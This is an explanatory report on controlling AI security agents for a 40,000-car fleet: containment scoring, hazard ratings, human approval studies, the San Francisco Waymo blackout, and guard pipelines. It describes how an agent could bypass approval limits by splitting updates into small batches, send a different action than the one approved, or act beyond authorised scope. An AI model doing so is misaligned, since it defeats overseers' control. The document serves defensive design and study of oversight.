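*AgentSOC* (Roy and Singh, 2026) proposes a formula for choosing between containment actions in an office network. The system scores each action on how well it contains the attack and how much it disrupts the business, then subtracts 0.3 times the disruption score from 0.7 times the containment score. In the paper's worked example, isolating a suspect workstation scores 0.92 for containment and 0.15 for disruption, which gives 0.599. Disabling the user's account scores 0.498 overall. Responses with a high projected impact then go to an analyst, while lower-risk ones run automatically, starting with a dry run and with a way to undo them.

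The formula alone would be dangerous in a fleet. If both scales run from 0 to 1, an action with perfect containment and the worst possible disruption scores 0.4, while an alert to an analyst, which contains and disrupts nothing, scores 0. Immobilising every car would therefore rank above alerting an analyst. The referral to an analyst makes the design reasonable, and a carmaker would have to set the threshold for referral before looking at any score. Roy and Singh tested a small prototype on a sample of 5,000 login events and an invented network of fifty machines, so there is little evidence yet of how the design performs in a real company.

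The prototype also discarded the innocent explanation for its example alert, because its map of the network listed no service or task that could account for the login. A supplier's faulty test tool would probably also be missing from a carmaker's map.

*ANASSA* (Papantoniou and Hilton, 2026), an untested design for agents that work with maps and location data, applies a similar principle. It bases human involvement on risk, consequence, uncertainty and the state of the evidence, and lets low-risk steps proceed within approved limits. For vehicles, six factors matter most.

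Severity means the worst credible result of the action, whatever the agent intended. Reversibility depends on whether the means of undoing the action still work afterward. A gateway rule that accidentally blocks messages from the telematics unit also blocks the correction, so someone has to visit each car. A mistake does more harm when it affects more vehicles, so an agent that suspects a problem in 60 cars out of 40,000 should face much stricter limits on acting on the rest. Whether the cars are moving can matter more than any of these factors.

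Waiting usually brings better evidence, but it also gives a real intruder longer to do damage. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real, *L* the harm it would do during the wait, and *H* the harm the action would do if there is no attack. Waiting is better when (1 − *p*) × *H* is greater than *p* × *L*. If the evidence fits an attack and a faulty tool equally well, *p* is 0.5, and the agent should wait whenever *H* is greater than *L*. If *p* is 0.1, acting at once makes sense only if *L* is more than nine times *H*.

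The comparison assumes that the approver will decide correctly, that the action would stop the attack, and that a person would take the same action if the attack were real. It also measures deaths and locked doors on the same scale, which few people would accept. A maker can avoid the worst of this by first ruling out any automatic action that could injure someone and using the comparison only for the rest.

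### Using the ratings that carmakers already have

Carmakers can base their severity estimates on ratings they already make under ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles. Engineers rate each hazard that a malfunction could cause on severity, exposure and controllability. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure, rated from E0 to E4, is how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous; E4 can mean more than a tenth of its operating time. Controllability, rated from C0 to C3, is how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm; at C3, fewer than nine in ten drivers could be expected to avoid it.

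The three ratings together give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, which determines how strict the engineering must be. When none of the ratings is zero, the standard's table is equivalent to adding them: a total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower total requires only ordinary quality management.

On a motorway, a command that cuts drive power might rate S3, E4 and C2, which adds up to 9, or ASIL C. An engineer who thinks most drivers could easily coast to the hard shoulder would choose C1 and get ASIL B. In a parked car, the same command injures nobody and gets no ASIL. A maker could require human approval for any agent action that might cause a hazard rated A or higher, and make the agent unable to take actions that might cause one rated C or D. ISO 26262 contains no such rule, since its ratings were designed for malfunctions and not for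 a security agent's decisions, but they fit this purpose well.

The lookup needs two adjustments. First, it has to start from what could happen on the road, not from which ECU receives the software. A hazard analysis has a separate entry for "sudden loss of drive power" whichever unit causes it, even a telematics unit, as in Jeep's case. Second, it has to account for exposure across the whole fleet. A situation that takes up 1 percent of driving time counts as fairly rare for one car. But if 1,000 of the 40,000 cars are moving at 2 a.m., about ten of them are in that situation at any moment, and a command to the whole fleet reaches all ten.

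ISO/SAE 21434 rates the other half of the comparison, the damage an attacker could do, as severe, major, moderate or negligible in each of four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy. The safety scale follows ISO 26262, so severe corresponds to S3 and negligible to S0. The operational category is useful for actions that hurt nobody but leave owners without a working car. Neither set of ratings covers how fast an attack spreads or whether the maker can undo a mistake, so the maker has to add both factors.

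### The forty thousand cars, graded

The table applies these factors to the agent's five possible tool calls. The table's limits are proposals for this example, not figures from a standard.

| Action | Who decides | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Log the finding | The agent, with review afterwards | It changes nothing in any car, and a delay could lose evidence |
| Alert an analyst | The agent; if nobody answers within five minutes, it calls a second person | A false alarm costs a little sleep, and every slower form of control depends on someone being awake |
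| Block a remote service, such as unlocking by phone | The agent, under a playbook that two people approved in advance; the block ends after an hour unless a person extends it | It does not affect how a car drives, and the maker can lift it from its own servers. Owners need another way in, such as a key card or a staffed hotline |
| Push a new gateway configuration | Two people, for a few parked cars first and then in stages | A wrong rule could stop a message that the brakes need. The suspect gateway also handles both the new rules and the confirmation, so nobody can be sure that the change worked or that a second change would undo it |
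| Immobilise the cars | Nobody for moving cars. For parked cars, two people, one of them responsible for vehicle safety, and only to prevent starting | The harm could be fatal while a car is moving. Even a parked car may be someone's only way to a hospital |

The agent therefore has no influence over how its actions are graded. Otherwise, an agent that mistakes a harmful configuration for a harmless one could exempt it from approval.

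The staged release in the fourth row takes time, and a manufacturer that fears a fast attack might object to it. But staging can expose a faulty configuration while it affects only five parked cars, which one mechanic can fix. The same failure in 40,000 cars could be the worst outcome of the night, whether or not there was an intruder.

### When waiting is the more dangerous choice

Suppose that at 2.10 a.m. the agent finds that the sixty gateways are reaching other cars through the service that unlocks doors by phone, and that the number of affected cars is doubling every five minutes. By 2.30, 960 cars would be affected, and by 2.50 more than 15,000. The intruder would have the whole fleet before 3 a.m. An engineer who needs forty minutes to wake up, log in and read the evidence could not approve an action until 2.50, when it would no longer help much.

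Blocking the service at 2.10 would keep the number near sixty. If the agent has misread the logs, some owners can't open their cars by phone for up to an hour. Waiting could do so much more harm that the agent should block the service even if it is far from certain. In the table, the block is therefore a playbook action that needs no approval during the incident. This argument for acting quickly does not apply to immobilising the cars, because that could cause a crash, and a spreading attack does not make such a crash less likely.

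Stopping a bad update raises the same problem without an attacker. While Jeep's faulty software was on offer, any owner who accepted it could lose drive power on the road. An agent that noticed a cluster of error messages could safely withdraw the offer without asking anyone, because cars that had not installed the update would keep their old software and the maker could resume the release later. An exception would be an update that fixes a vulnerability that intruders are already exploiting, because withdrawing it could do harm. A person should approve restarting any release.

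### Germany's technical supervision

German law already has a human approval point for driving, though not for security. Sections 1d to 1f of the Road Traffic Act (StVG), which date from 2021, apply it to cars that operate without a driver in an approved operating area.

The Act still relies on a driver in cars it calls highly or fully automated. The driver may turn away from the traffic but must stay alert enough to take over. The statute, as printed in Haufe's *§§ 1*, requires the system to warn the driver in time, and the driver must then take over without delay (sections 1a and 1b). A driverless car has nobody to warn, so the Act replaces the driver with a "technical supervision", a person who may sit in a control centre and need not watch the journey continuously.

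According to Rödl & Partner's *Innovationspapier autonomes Fahren*, a law firm's paper on the draft Act, the supervisor can only release or specify manoeuvres and deactivate the vehicle, while the vehicle plans and carries out all steering itself. Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks the lane and the only way past is across a solid line. Under section 1e, the vehicle first brings itself to a safe stop, because it could continue only by breaking a traffic rule. It then proposes a way round and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge it. Section 1f(2) in the Bundestag's 2021 *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* requires the supervisor to assess the manoeuvre and, if the data allow a judgement and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic, to release the vehicle for it.

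The arrangement works because the car has already stopped before the supervisor has to decide. Waiting five minutes for an answer annoys the passengers and perhaps the drivers behind them, but it doesn't usually make the situation more dangerous. If the supervisor specifies a manoeuvre that would endanger people, section 1e requires the vehicle to reject it and stay in, or return to, a safe state.

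A security agent can rarely wait safely for a human, because an intruder doesn't stop in the meantime. A carmaker can make waiting safer with a short, reversible block that holds the attack back until a person arrives. It can also limit what people are able to approve, since two tired approvers should be no more able than the agent to cut power to a moving car.

The Act requires the technical supervision to be a natural person, so neither an AI agent nor a company can hold the role. *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), by the German digital industry association Bitkom, proposes letting an organisation hold it, with operational tasks clearly assigned inside the organisation, so that larger fleets become practical. This would make it easier to share the work among shifts and specialists, but it could also make it harder to establish who released a particular manoeuvre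 unless the organisation records a name each time. One security chief in Thurner and colleagues' study raised the same problem about language models, asking whether the analyst, the manager, the security chief or the vendor is responsible for a mistake.

### Governing actions instead of reasoning

These controls all apply to an agent's actions. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026) argues in *Governing Actions, Not Agents* for putting the control at the point where an action has an irreversible effect. A maker could instead supervise how the agent thinks, for example by having people or another program read its plans and stop it when the reasoning looks wrong.

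Salfeld-Nebgen proposes controlling agents as institutions control powerful people, by checking conditions for high-risk actions rather than monitoring thoughts. Before a doctor can prescribe a controlled drug, for example, the system requires a verified patient record, a check for dangerous drug interactions and a valid licence, each from a separate source. Similarly, an agent may plan as it likes, but it has no authority to carry out a high-risk action itself. It has to collect attestations, which are signed statements from independent sources that a particular condition holds for that action. A fixed rule then determines whether the action is allowed. In the paper's software example, the conditions include passed tests, at least two approvals from reviewers and no serious known vulnerabilities.

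Requiring evidence before an agent acts suits vehicles for two reasons. First, an agent can write a convincing explanation for a bad decision, so an analyst should rely on a signed result from the test bench to confirm that the new gateway rules were tested. Second, the maker needs to control only a limited number of actions, while an agent may produce pages of reasoning for every log it reads. Under this approach, the human approvals in the table are one of several kinds of required evidence.

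Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that the model leaves some problems unsolved. Someone still has to decide which actions count as high-risk. A signed statement may be false if its source is compromised, and in the example, the obvious source for whether a car is parked may be a message that passes through the suspect gateway. Statements can also go out of date. A car that was stopped at a red light when the agent asked may be moving when the command arrives, so the evidence needs to expire very quickly and the car should check again itself. The paper describes a proof-of-concept program and two worked examples, but no trial measuring how often such a system stops a harmful action.

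The model's weakest point is that individually harmless actions can add up to harm. Salfeld-Nebgen concedes that the model does not stop an agent from breaking a harmful goal into steps that each meet the rules. This can happen even if the agent has no bad intentions. If a maker requires approval for any configuration that goes to more than a hundred cars, an agent that finds smaller batches go through faster can reach all 40,000 cars in 400 batches without approval. Different actions can also combine. Blocking the phone app may be harmless while owners have a key card, and disabling a batch of key cards may be harmless while the app works, but together they can lock an owner out of the car on a winter night.

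Salfeld-Nebgen suggests human review of new or unusual patterns as a supplement. Running totals would help with the batches. The limit of a hundred cars should apply to everything all agents send within, say, a week, since two agents could otherwise split the work. Totals would not catch the key cards, because neither action is large. To catch those, someone has to check the state each car would be in after the next step, or read the agent's plan before it starts. Supervising the reasoning is therefore still useful for spotting combinations that no rule about single actions anticipated.

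## Do human approvers catch bad actions?

The gateway configuration in the example needs approval from two people, which helps only if they would notice a bad configuration. In one experiment, 1,053 paid testers refused fewer than one in seven clearly dangerous commands. Smaller studies suggest that approvers do better when they take more time and know the subject well. No known published experiment has tested people approving an AI agent's actions on vehicles, so most of the evidence comes from programmers. The best evidence from the road comes from an evening in San Francisco when robotaxis sent their human assistants more questions than the assistants could answer.

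### Why people approve too easily

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also describes anchoring bias, which makes people more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own. For example, an analyst who opens a request headed "Contain gateway intrusion" reads the agent's conclusion before seeing any log entries.

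Vigilance decline is the loss of attention that sets in when people watch for rare events. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. The volunteers missed more jumps after the first half hour.

Approval fatigue comes from too many requests, not too few events. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. Staff in a vehicle security operations centre could lose attention for both reasons if months of quiet nights are followed by hundreds of requests in an hour.

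The best-known failure of human monitoring in a self-driving car happened in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. An Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software never classified her as a pedestrian. The operator behind the wheel, whose job was to take over in such a case, was looking at her phone until about a second before the impact.

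That operator had to watch continuously and decide for herself when to act. An approver has an easier task because a request shows when to look, but it does not ensure that the approver looks closely.

### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, used to ask users by default before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of these requests. That rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, since most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve them too. It is more worrying that some 62 percent of users have at some point bypassed the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

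In a controlled test, Anthropic hired testers through a research firm to do programming work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated check that Anthropic offers as a replacement for approval requests blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

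Human approvers added very little to the automated check. They refused only six commands that it allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. A second person would not have helped much either. If two approvers each had an independent 13.6 percent chance of refusing a bad command, at least one would refuse it about 25 percent of the time. Real approvers would probably do worse because they look at the same screen and the same misleading log.

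Anthropic published these figures to argue for its own automated check. The testers worked on code that wasn't theirs, and nothing depended on their answers. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. An engineer responsible for 40,000 real cars would probably refuse more often. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, not from following the same people as they tire.

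Users treat plans differently from commands, rejecting 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Some may want a different plan without seeing any danger in the first. Still, a plan covers many commands, so people see fewer requests and can judge how the steps fit together. This is a reason to ask an engineer to approve a whole update campaign before it starts, as well as its riskiest steps.

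Despite its results, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Sending software to a fleet of cars is at least as serious as most such changes.

### Faults that pass the tests

An approver who misses an obviously dangerous command is unlikely to catch a subtle fault in a vehicle's code. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of such faults with 36 people who wrote Python programs with a coding agent. Each participant did six tasks. In two, the agent's code broke a requirement but passed the tests the participants could run. In another two, the tests failed and a comment pointed out the fault. In the last two, the code was correct. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions.

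Participants found and fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 tasks. In 79 percent of the failed tasks with a valid rating, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5, so an approver's confidence is a poor guide to whether the approval was sound. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time may have gone into the repair.

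Skill in the subject helped. People who rated themselves advanced in Python resolved 57 percent of the hidden faults, compared with 17 percent for beginners, though each group had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A carmaker choosing someone to approve gateway rules should therefore look first for knowledge of gateways.

A visible failure made participants more careful, but perhaps not for long. They caught a hidden fault in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the very next task, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These are small numbers from a laboratory, but if the effect holds, a single routine request could make an analyst who has just seen a bad one less careful again.

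The October 2025 Jeep update had a hidden fault, so an approver who checked only whether it installed successfully would have seen no reason to stop it.

A better display may not solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with twelve people who checked the work of an agent that operates a web browser. One participant believed an entry in the agent's log that it had put three items in a shopping cart, but the cart held only two. An engineer who relies on the suspect gateway's own confirmation of its new rules could make the same mistake.

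For the last study, the researchers built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error, they were more confident the agent was right. With twelve participants, the study could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy. In the earlier studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had followed a reasonable process.

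Faster agents also give people more to check. Anthropic reports that users of its automated check on team and enterprise plans submit about 25 percent more code changes. If the number of reviewers stays the same, they have about a fifth less time for each change. At Nuro, an Anthropic customer that develops self-driving technology, agents work overnight and deliver finished changes for people to review in the morning.

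All these studies examined conditions that differ from those in a vehicle security operations centre. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments on oversight use narrow, artificial tasks. None of the studies described here followed the same approvers through months of night shifts. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that run computer networks and IT systems, found fairly strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less complete evidence for agents that change configurations, as the agent in the example would do.

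### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had 829 robotaxis in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m., according to its filing with California's Public Utilities Commission (Waymo, 2026). The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car first requests confirmation from a remote assistant that it can cross, and waits until someone answers.

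Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and had few problems in the first hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above the usual level. Answers took longer, and some cars stood at intersections waiting for them. Waymo suspended its service at 5.55 p.m.

A stationary Waymo car blocked an ambulance that had set out at 5.14 p.m. for an address near Natoma and 7th Streets. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed on behalf of the city's emergency services, reports that staff called Waymo's hotline at 5.28 p.m. and again at 5.55 p.m. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. The filing does not establish whether the car was waiting for confirmation.

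Another Waymo car blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building near Grant Avenue. Mass Transit (2026) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie texted the company's chief executive about it at 5.46 p.m. At 5.53 p.m. a dispatcher was still on hold with the hotline. Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times that day, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. During an emergency in June 2025, dispatchers had also made five calls without an effective response.

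Suspending the service did not clear the streets at once. SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m. A stop button that only prevents new trips does not move cars already stopped in an intersection.

Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area. More than 96 percent ended with the car driving on by itself, and some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) summary of a city hearing on 2 March 2026 refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure seems to be the number of stops, not cars.

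At that hearing, Waymo said about 70 remote assistants are on duty at any time for its whole fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions*. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) puts the fleet at more than 2,500 cars, which would mean roughly one assistant for every 36 cars. That is enough if cars rarely need help, but not if hundreds of them reach dark traffic lights on the same evening.

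The explanation that staff received more requests than they could handle comes mainly from Waymo. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* speculates about other possible causes: lost mobile connections, cars that rejected their assistants' advice, and poor management of the queue. It also notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which assistants answered could matter. CBS News reports that cars did lose their mobile connection, which Waymo's filing doesn't mention. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars.

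Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives its cars there more information so they send fewer requests. At the hearing, it described more training for hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first. It declined to say when it would have more capacity to respond. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the American road safety regulator, told Cyprus Mail that the federal government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

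Marking blackouts doesn't help with other hazards, such as flooding. In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

### How quickly a queue grows

An approval system can work for years and then fail within minutes if requests surge. In a hypothetical example, two operators can each answer requests from 60 cars an hour, or 120 in total. On a normal evening they receive 60 requests an hour and are busy half the time. During a blackout they receive 600 an hour, so the queue grows by 480 an hour, or eight cars a minute.

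| Situation | Requests an hour | Operators | Cars waiting after 15 minutes | Wait for the last car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal evening | 60 | 2 | None | None |
| Blackout | 600 | 2 | 120 | 60 minutes |
| Blackout, twice the staff | 600 | 4 | 90 | 22.5 minutes |
| Blackout, half the requests | 300 | 2 | 45 | 22.5 minutes |
| Blackout, 70 percent fewer requests | 180 | 2 | 15 | 7.5 minutes |

The table assumes that requests arrive evenly and that operators answer them in order. Halving the requests shortens the wait as much as doubling the staff, and it also leaves half as many cars in the queue. A company can prepare this reduction in advance, whereas extra operators have to be at their desks when the lights go out.

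The operators could keep up without help if each spent 12 seconds on a request instead of a minute, but they would skip most of the checking. A company that measures only response times would see this as a success.

Attacks and faulty updates cause the same kind of surge, because they affect many cars at once. If the agent in the example sends a separate request for each of the sixty gateways, approvers must answer the same question sixty times. The agent should combine these into one request, and the maker should staff for the worst hour it can reasonably expect.

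### What a good request looks like

A poor approval request for the new gateway configuration would read "Apply security update to contain intrusion?", with yes and no buttons. It presents the agent's conclusion as fact and gives the approver nothing to check.

In a better approval request, the agent would state that 60 of 40,000 gateways are sending diagnostic requests that no workshop ordered, and that the cause could be an intruder or a faulty test tool. It would state what it could not find out, such as whether the supplier was running a test that night. It would list the messages that the new rules block and link to the test bench's own results. It would also name the few parked cars that would get the rules first and explain how to undo the change if their gateways stop responding.

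Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' results suggest that even this could make people more confident without making them more accurate. The maker could therefore ask approvers to check one important fact outside the agent's report, such as the supplier's test schedule. It could also show them the raw evidence and ask for their own assessment before revealing the agent's proposal. This could plausibly reduce anchoring, but it is untested with tired engineers at night.

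Approvers also need to see few enough requests to take each one seriously. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) cites a global study in which office security teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67 percent of them. Requiring approval only for actions that could cause real harm reduces the total number of requests, and changing shifts before people have answered dozens reduces the number each person handles.

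Feedback may also help. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants resolved 28 percent of the hidden faults in the first round and 51 percent in the second, after seeing how their first solutions turned out. Practice could explain part of the improvement. A carmaker could tell its approvers what happened after their earlier decisions and occasionally plant requests to test them.

Engineers have to be free to refuse an action. An engineer who needs a manager's permission to refuse, or who expects a reprimand if an update goes out late, will tend to approve. None of the experiments measured this pressure, which is probably stronger in a company than in a laboratory. Refusal should take one click, just like approval, and the engineer should be able to ask the agent for more evidence without approving or refusing.

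Finally, the maker has to decide what the agent does if nobody answers. In that case, the agent should not send the gateway configuration. The one-hour block on unlocking by phone is a harder case, because if the intruder is real, the attack can resume when the block ends. The agent should therefore start calling more people well before the hour is up.

Stopping is a safe default for a robotaxi only in a suitable place. German law requires a driverless car to stop safely before it consults its technical supervision, but cars in San Francisco waited in intersections. According to Smith, a car that pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, arguably does not qualify as fully able to handle such situations by itself.

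### Does the approver mainly take the blame?

Critics of human oversight argue that it mainly provides someone to blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone" because, like the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, the human operator absorbs the responsibility and protects the company that built the system.

The Uber crash partly supports this view. The Safety Board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but it also found that Uber had assessed its safety risks poorly, supervised its operators ineffectively and done too little about their complacency. Prosecutors did not charge the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

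An engineer who has twelve seconds to judge a gateway configuration would be in a similar position. If the configuration disabled a thousand cars, the record would show that the engineer had approved it. But the paid testers rarely noticed a dangerous command, so the maker could not reasonably claim that this approval had made the action safe.

Civil liability is harder to shift in this way. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, an employee's approval does not free the maker from liability for a defective update. This protects victims, but the employee could still face dismissal or prosecution.

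The objection is strongest against frequent approvals of single commands, where people have little time and refuse almost nothing, and weaker against a rare decision about a whole plan by someone who knows the system and can refuse the plan. A maker can find out whether its approvals work by comparing how often approvers refuse harmful requests with how often they refuse harmless ones. If the two rates are about the same, the approvals record who agreed to each action but provide no protection. To judge an individual approver fairly after an accident, investigators would also need to know what was on the screen, how long the person had to decide and how many other requests were waiting.

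## What can automatic checks outside the agent enforce?

In experiments so far, human approvers have missed most dangerous actions, so a carmaker also needs automatic checks that don't depend on anyone's attention. These checks, or guards, work well for rules that depend on facts a program can look up. For example, a guard can refuse every command to cut the drive power of a moving car, whatever reasons the agent gives. Guards work poorly for rules that depend on what someone meant, and they can't determine whether sixty gateways have an intruder or a faulty test tool.

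### Why instructions are not enough

The simplest way to limit an agent is to write the limits into its prompt, the text that the model reads before it starts work. Agents usually obey such limits. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use office software, includes 165 tasks with at least one explicit prohibition. Across sixteen runs, the agents respected every prohibition in 84.8 to 95.2 percent of these tasks. The model that complied most often ranked only 14th overall, so a carmaker cannot assume that the most capable model will also be the most compliant.

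Adding rules to a prompt can make a model break them more often. *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) compared response plans that two language models drafted for 200 real security incidents at a financial firm, with and without the approval rules in the prompt. Adding the rules lowered the share of GPT-5.2's plans that broke a rule from 54 to 47 percent, but raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's share from 36 to 87 percent. Claude may have treated the rules as a list of steps to include, but this is a guess.

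The evidence from cars is similar. *From Intent to Action* (Afroze, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 202 voice requests. Each model was given the speaker's identity, the state of the car and the available tools, and had to choose one of seven responses, such as carrying out the request, refusing it, asking for confirmation or leaving the driver to do it by hand. Carrying out the request immediately was wrong in 161 cases. Three commercial models chose to do so in two or three of those cases each, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that can run offline, did so in 22.

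Stricter wording does not solve the problem. When the even smaller Llama 3.2 3B received only general safety advice, it never wrongly carried out a request, but it also refused all 41 that it should have carried out. Afroze and colleagues conclude that a separate layer must check permissions and the state of the vehicle before any action is taken. Their test also assumes that the car has transcribed the driver's words correctly, which real cars sometimes fail to do.

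During 2026, agents at leading AI developers also acted outside the scope that their operators had authorised.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent may follow a rule on one attempt and break it on another in the same situation. Kirmayr, Stappen and André (2026), from BMW and Augsburg University, measured this in a simulated car in *CAR-bench*. They gave agents 58 tools and 19 policies, one of which forbids turning on the high beams while the fog lights are on. A language model plays the driver. Code checks compliance with 12 of the policies, and another language model judges the remaining 7.

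Each agent attempts every task three times. Some tasks are ordinary requests. In others, the researchers have removed a tool or a piece of data, so the agent should admit that it cannot help. The rest are ambiguous, and the agent has to look up the driver's preferences or ask. On the leaderboard that Kirmayr and colleagues maintain, Claude Opus 4.6 was in first place in June 2026, with these results:

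| Type of task | Solved at least once in three attempts | Solved in all three |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 93% | 80% |
| Request the car cannot fulfil | 71% | 48% |
| Ambiguous request | 68% | 46% |

Claude Opus 4.6 solved an average of 58 percent of tasks in all three attempts, compared with 54 percent for GPT-5, the best model in the original paper. On 13 of the 100 ordinary tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. A carmaker that tested each task only once before release could easily have recorded many of these 13 as passes.

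In one example of such a failure from the benchmark, a driver asks for the sunroof to open halfway. The agent opens the sunshade, as the policy requires, and then the sunroof, but it never checks the weather, which the policy also requires. The sunroof ends up where the driver wanted it, so someone who looked only at the result would see nothing wrong.

About 80 percent of GPT-5's persistent failures on ordinary tasks came from acting before it had the necessary information. In a separate analysis of five attempts per task, mistakes by the simulated driver were the only cause of failure in 6 of the 100 ordinary tasks, so the scores slightly understate what agents can do.

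Kirmayr and colleagues deliberately left compliance to the agent, but they note that rule-based safety layers in production cars would typically check safety-critical actions again. Their scores therefore measure how much such a layer would have to catch.

### One tool call, step by step

A guard works only if the agent cannot bypass it, so the agent should not hold the keys that vehicles accept. The agent sends each proposed tool call to the guard, and only the guard can forward it. Suppose the agent in the security operations centre proposes sending the new gateway configuration to five parked cars. A well-designed guard would go through eight steps.

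1. **Identity.** The guard establishes which agent is calling, from a credential that no other program shares.
2. **Permission.** It looks up whether this agent may send gateway configurations at all. An agent that only sorts alerts may not, whatever reasons it gives.
3. **Vehicle state.** It collects the facts that the rules need, such as whether each car is parked and has enough battery charge. It gets them from the vehicles or the maker's databases, not from the agent.
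4. **Rule check.** It compares the call with fixed rules. The file must be the one that passed on the test bench, for instance, and the first stage may include no more than five cars.
5. **Approval check.** It confirms that two named people approved this file for these five cars, and that their approval has not expired.
6. **Execution.** It sends the command with a short expiry time. Each car checks for itself that the command is genuine and that it is still parked.
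7. **Verification.** It finds out what actually happened. Since a compromised gateway could falsely confirm the change, the guard also checks whether the ECUs behind the gateway still receive their messages.
8. **Rollback.** If something is wrong, or no answer arrives in time, it restores the old configuration and cancels the next stage.

The approval check comes late so that people see only requests that could go ahead. Since a car's state may change while they decide, the guard should repeat the third and fourth steps once it has the approvals.

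The action an agent carries out should also match the one a person approved. *Policy as Code* (Matveev, 2026) describes an in-car assistant that stores the complete pending action while it waits for the driver's answer, then carries out exactly that action. Without this, an agent could ask about one configuration and send another, perhaps because it tried to improve the file in the meantime.

Rollback is the least dependable step, because a bad gateway rule may block the update that would correct it. The car can partly solve this by automatically restoring its old configuration unless the back end confirms the new one within, say, ten minutes. Network engineers protect remote routers in the same way. However, a compromised gateway could ignore the timer, so rollback protects better against mistakes than against intruders.

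Eslami and Yu propose that the last check before a vehicle's controls should be stateless, meaning it evaluates each proposal without any record of earlier ones. Such a check is easy to test because the same input always produces the same result. But it cannot keep the running totals needed to detect an update split into small batches, so a guard on the manufacturer's servers should keep them.

### A rule about windows

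A guard can fairly easily check a single action against a list, but it also has to notice when one action makes another necessary. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Bueno Momcilovic, 2026) presents AgentGuardUtil, a guard that does this. Its developers at fortiss, a research institute in Munich, entered it in a competition based on CAR-bench.

One CAR-bench policy requires the agent to close every window that is more than 20 percent open when it switches on the air conditioning. At the start of a conversation, a language model translates this policy into a rule that specifies which tool reads the window positions, which values to compare with 20, and which command closes a window that is open further than that. From then on, ordinary code applies the rule without calling a model.

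Suppose the driver's window is 25 percent open, the front passenger's 100 percent, and the rear windows 0 and 10 percent. The agent proposes only to switch on the air conditioning. The guard calculates the car's resulting state and finds two windows above the limit. It sends the draft back with a ready-made command for each of them. The agent adds the commands, the guard repeats the calculation, and the draft passes.

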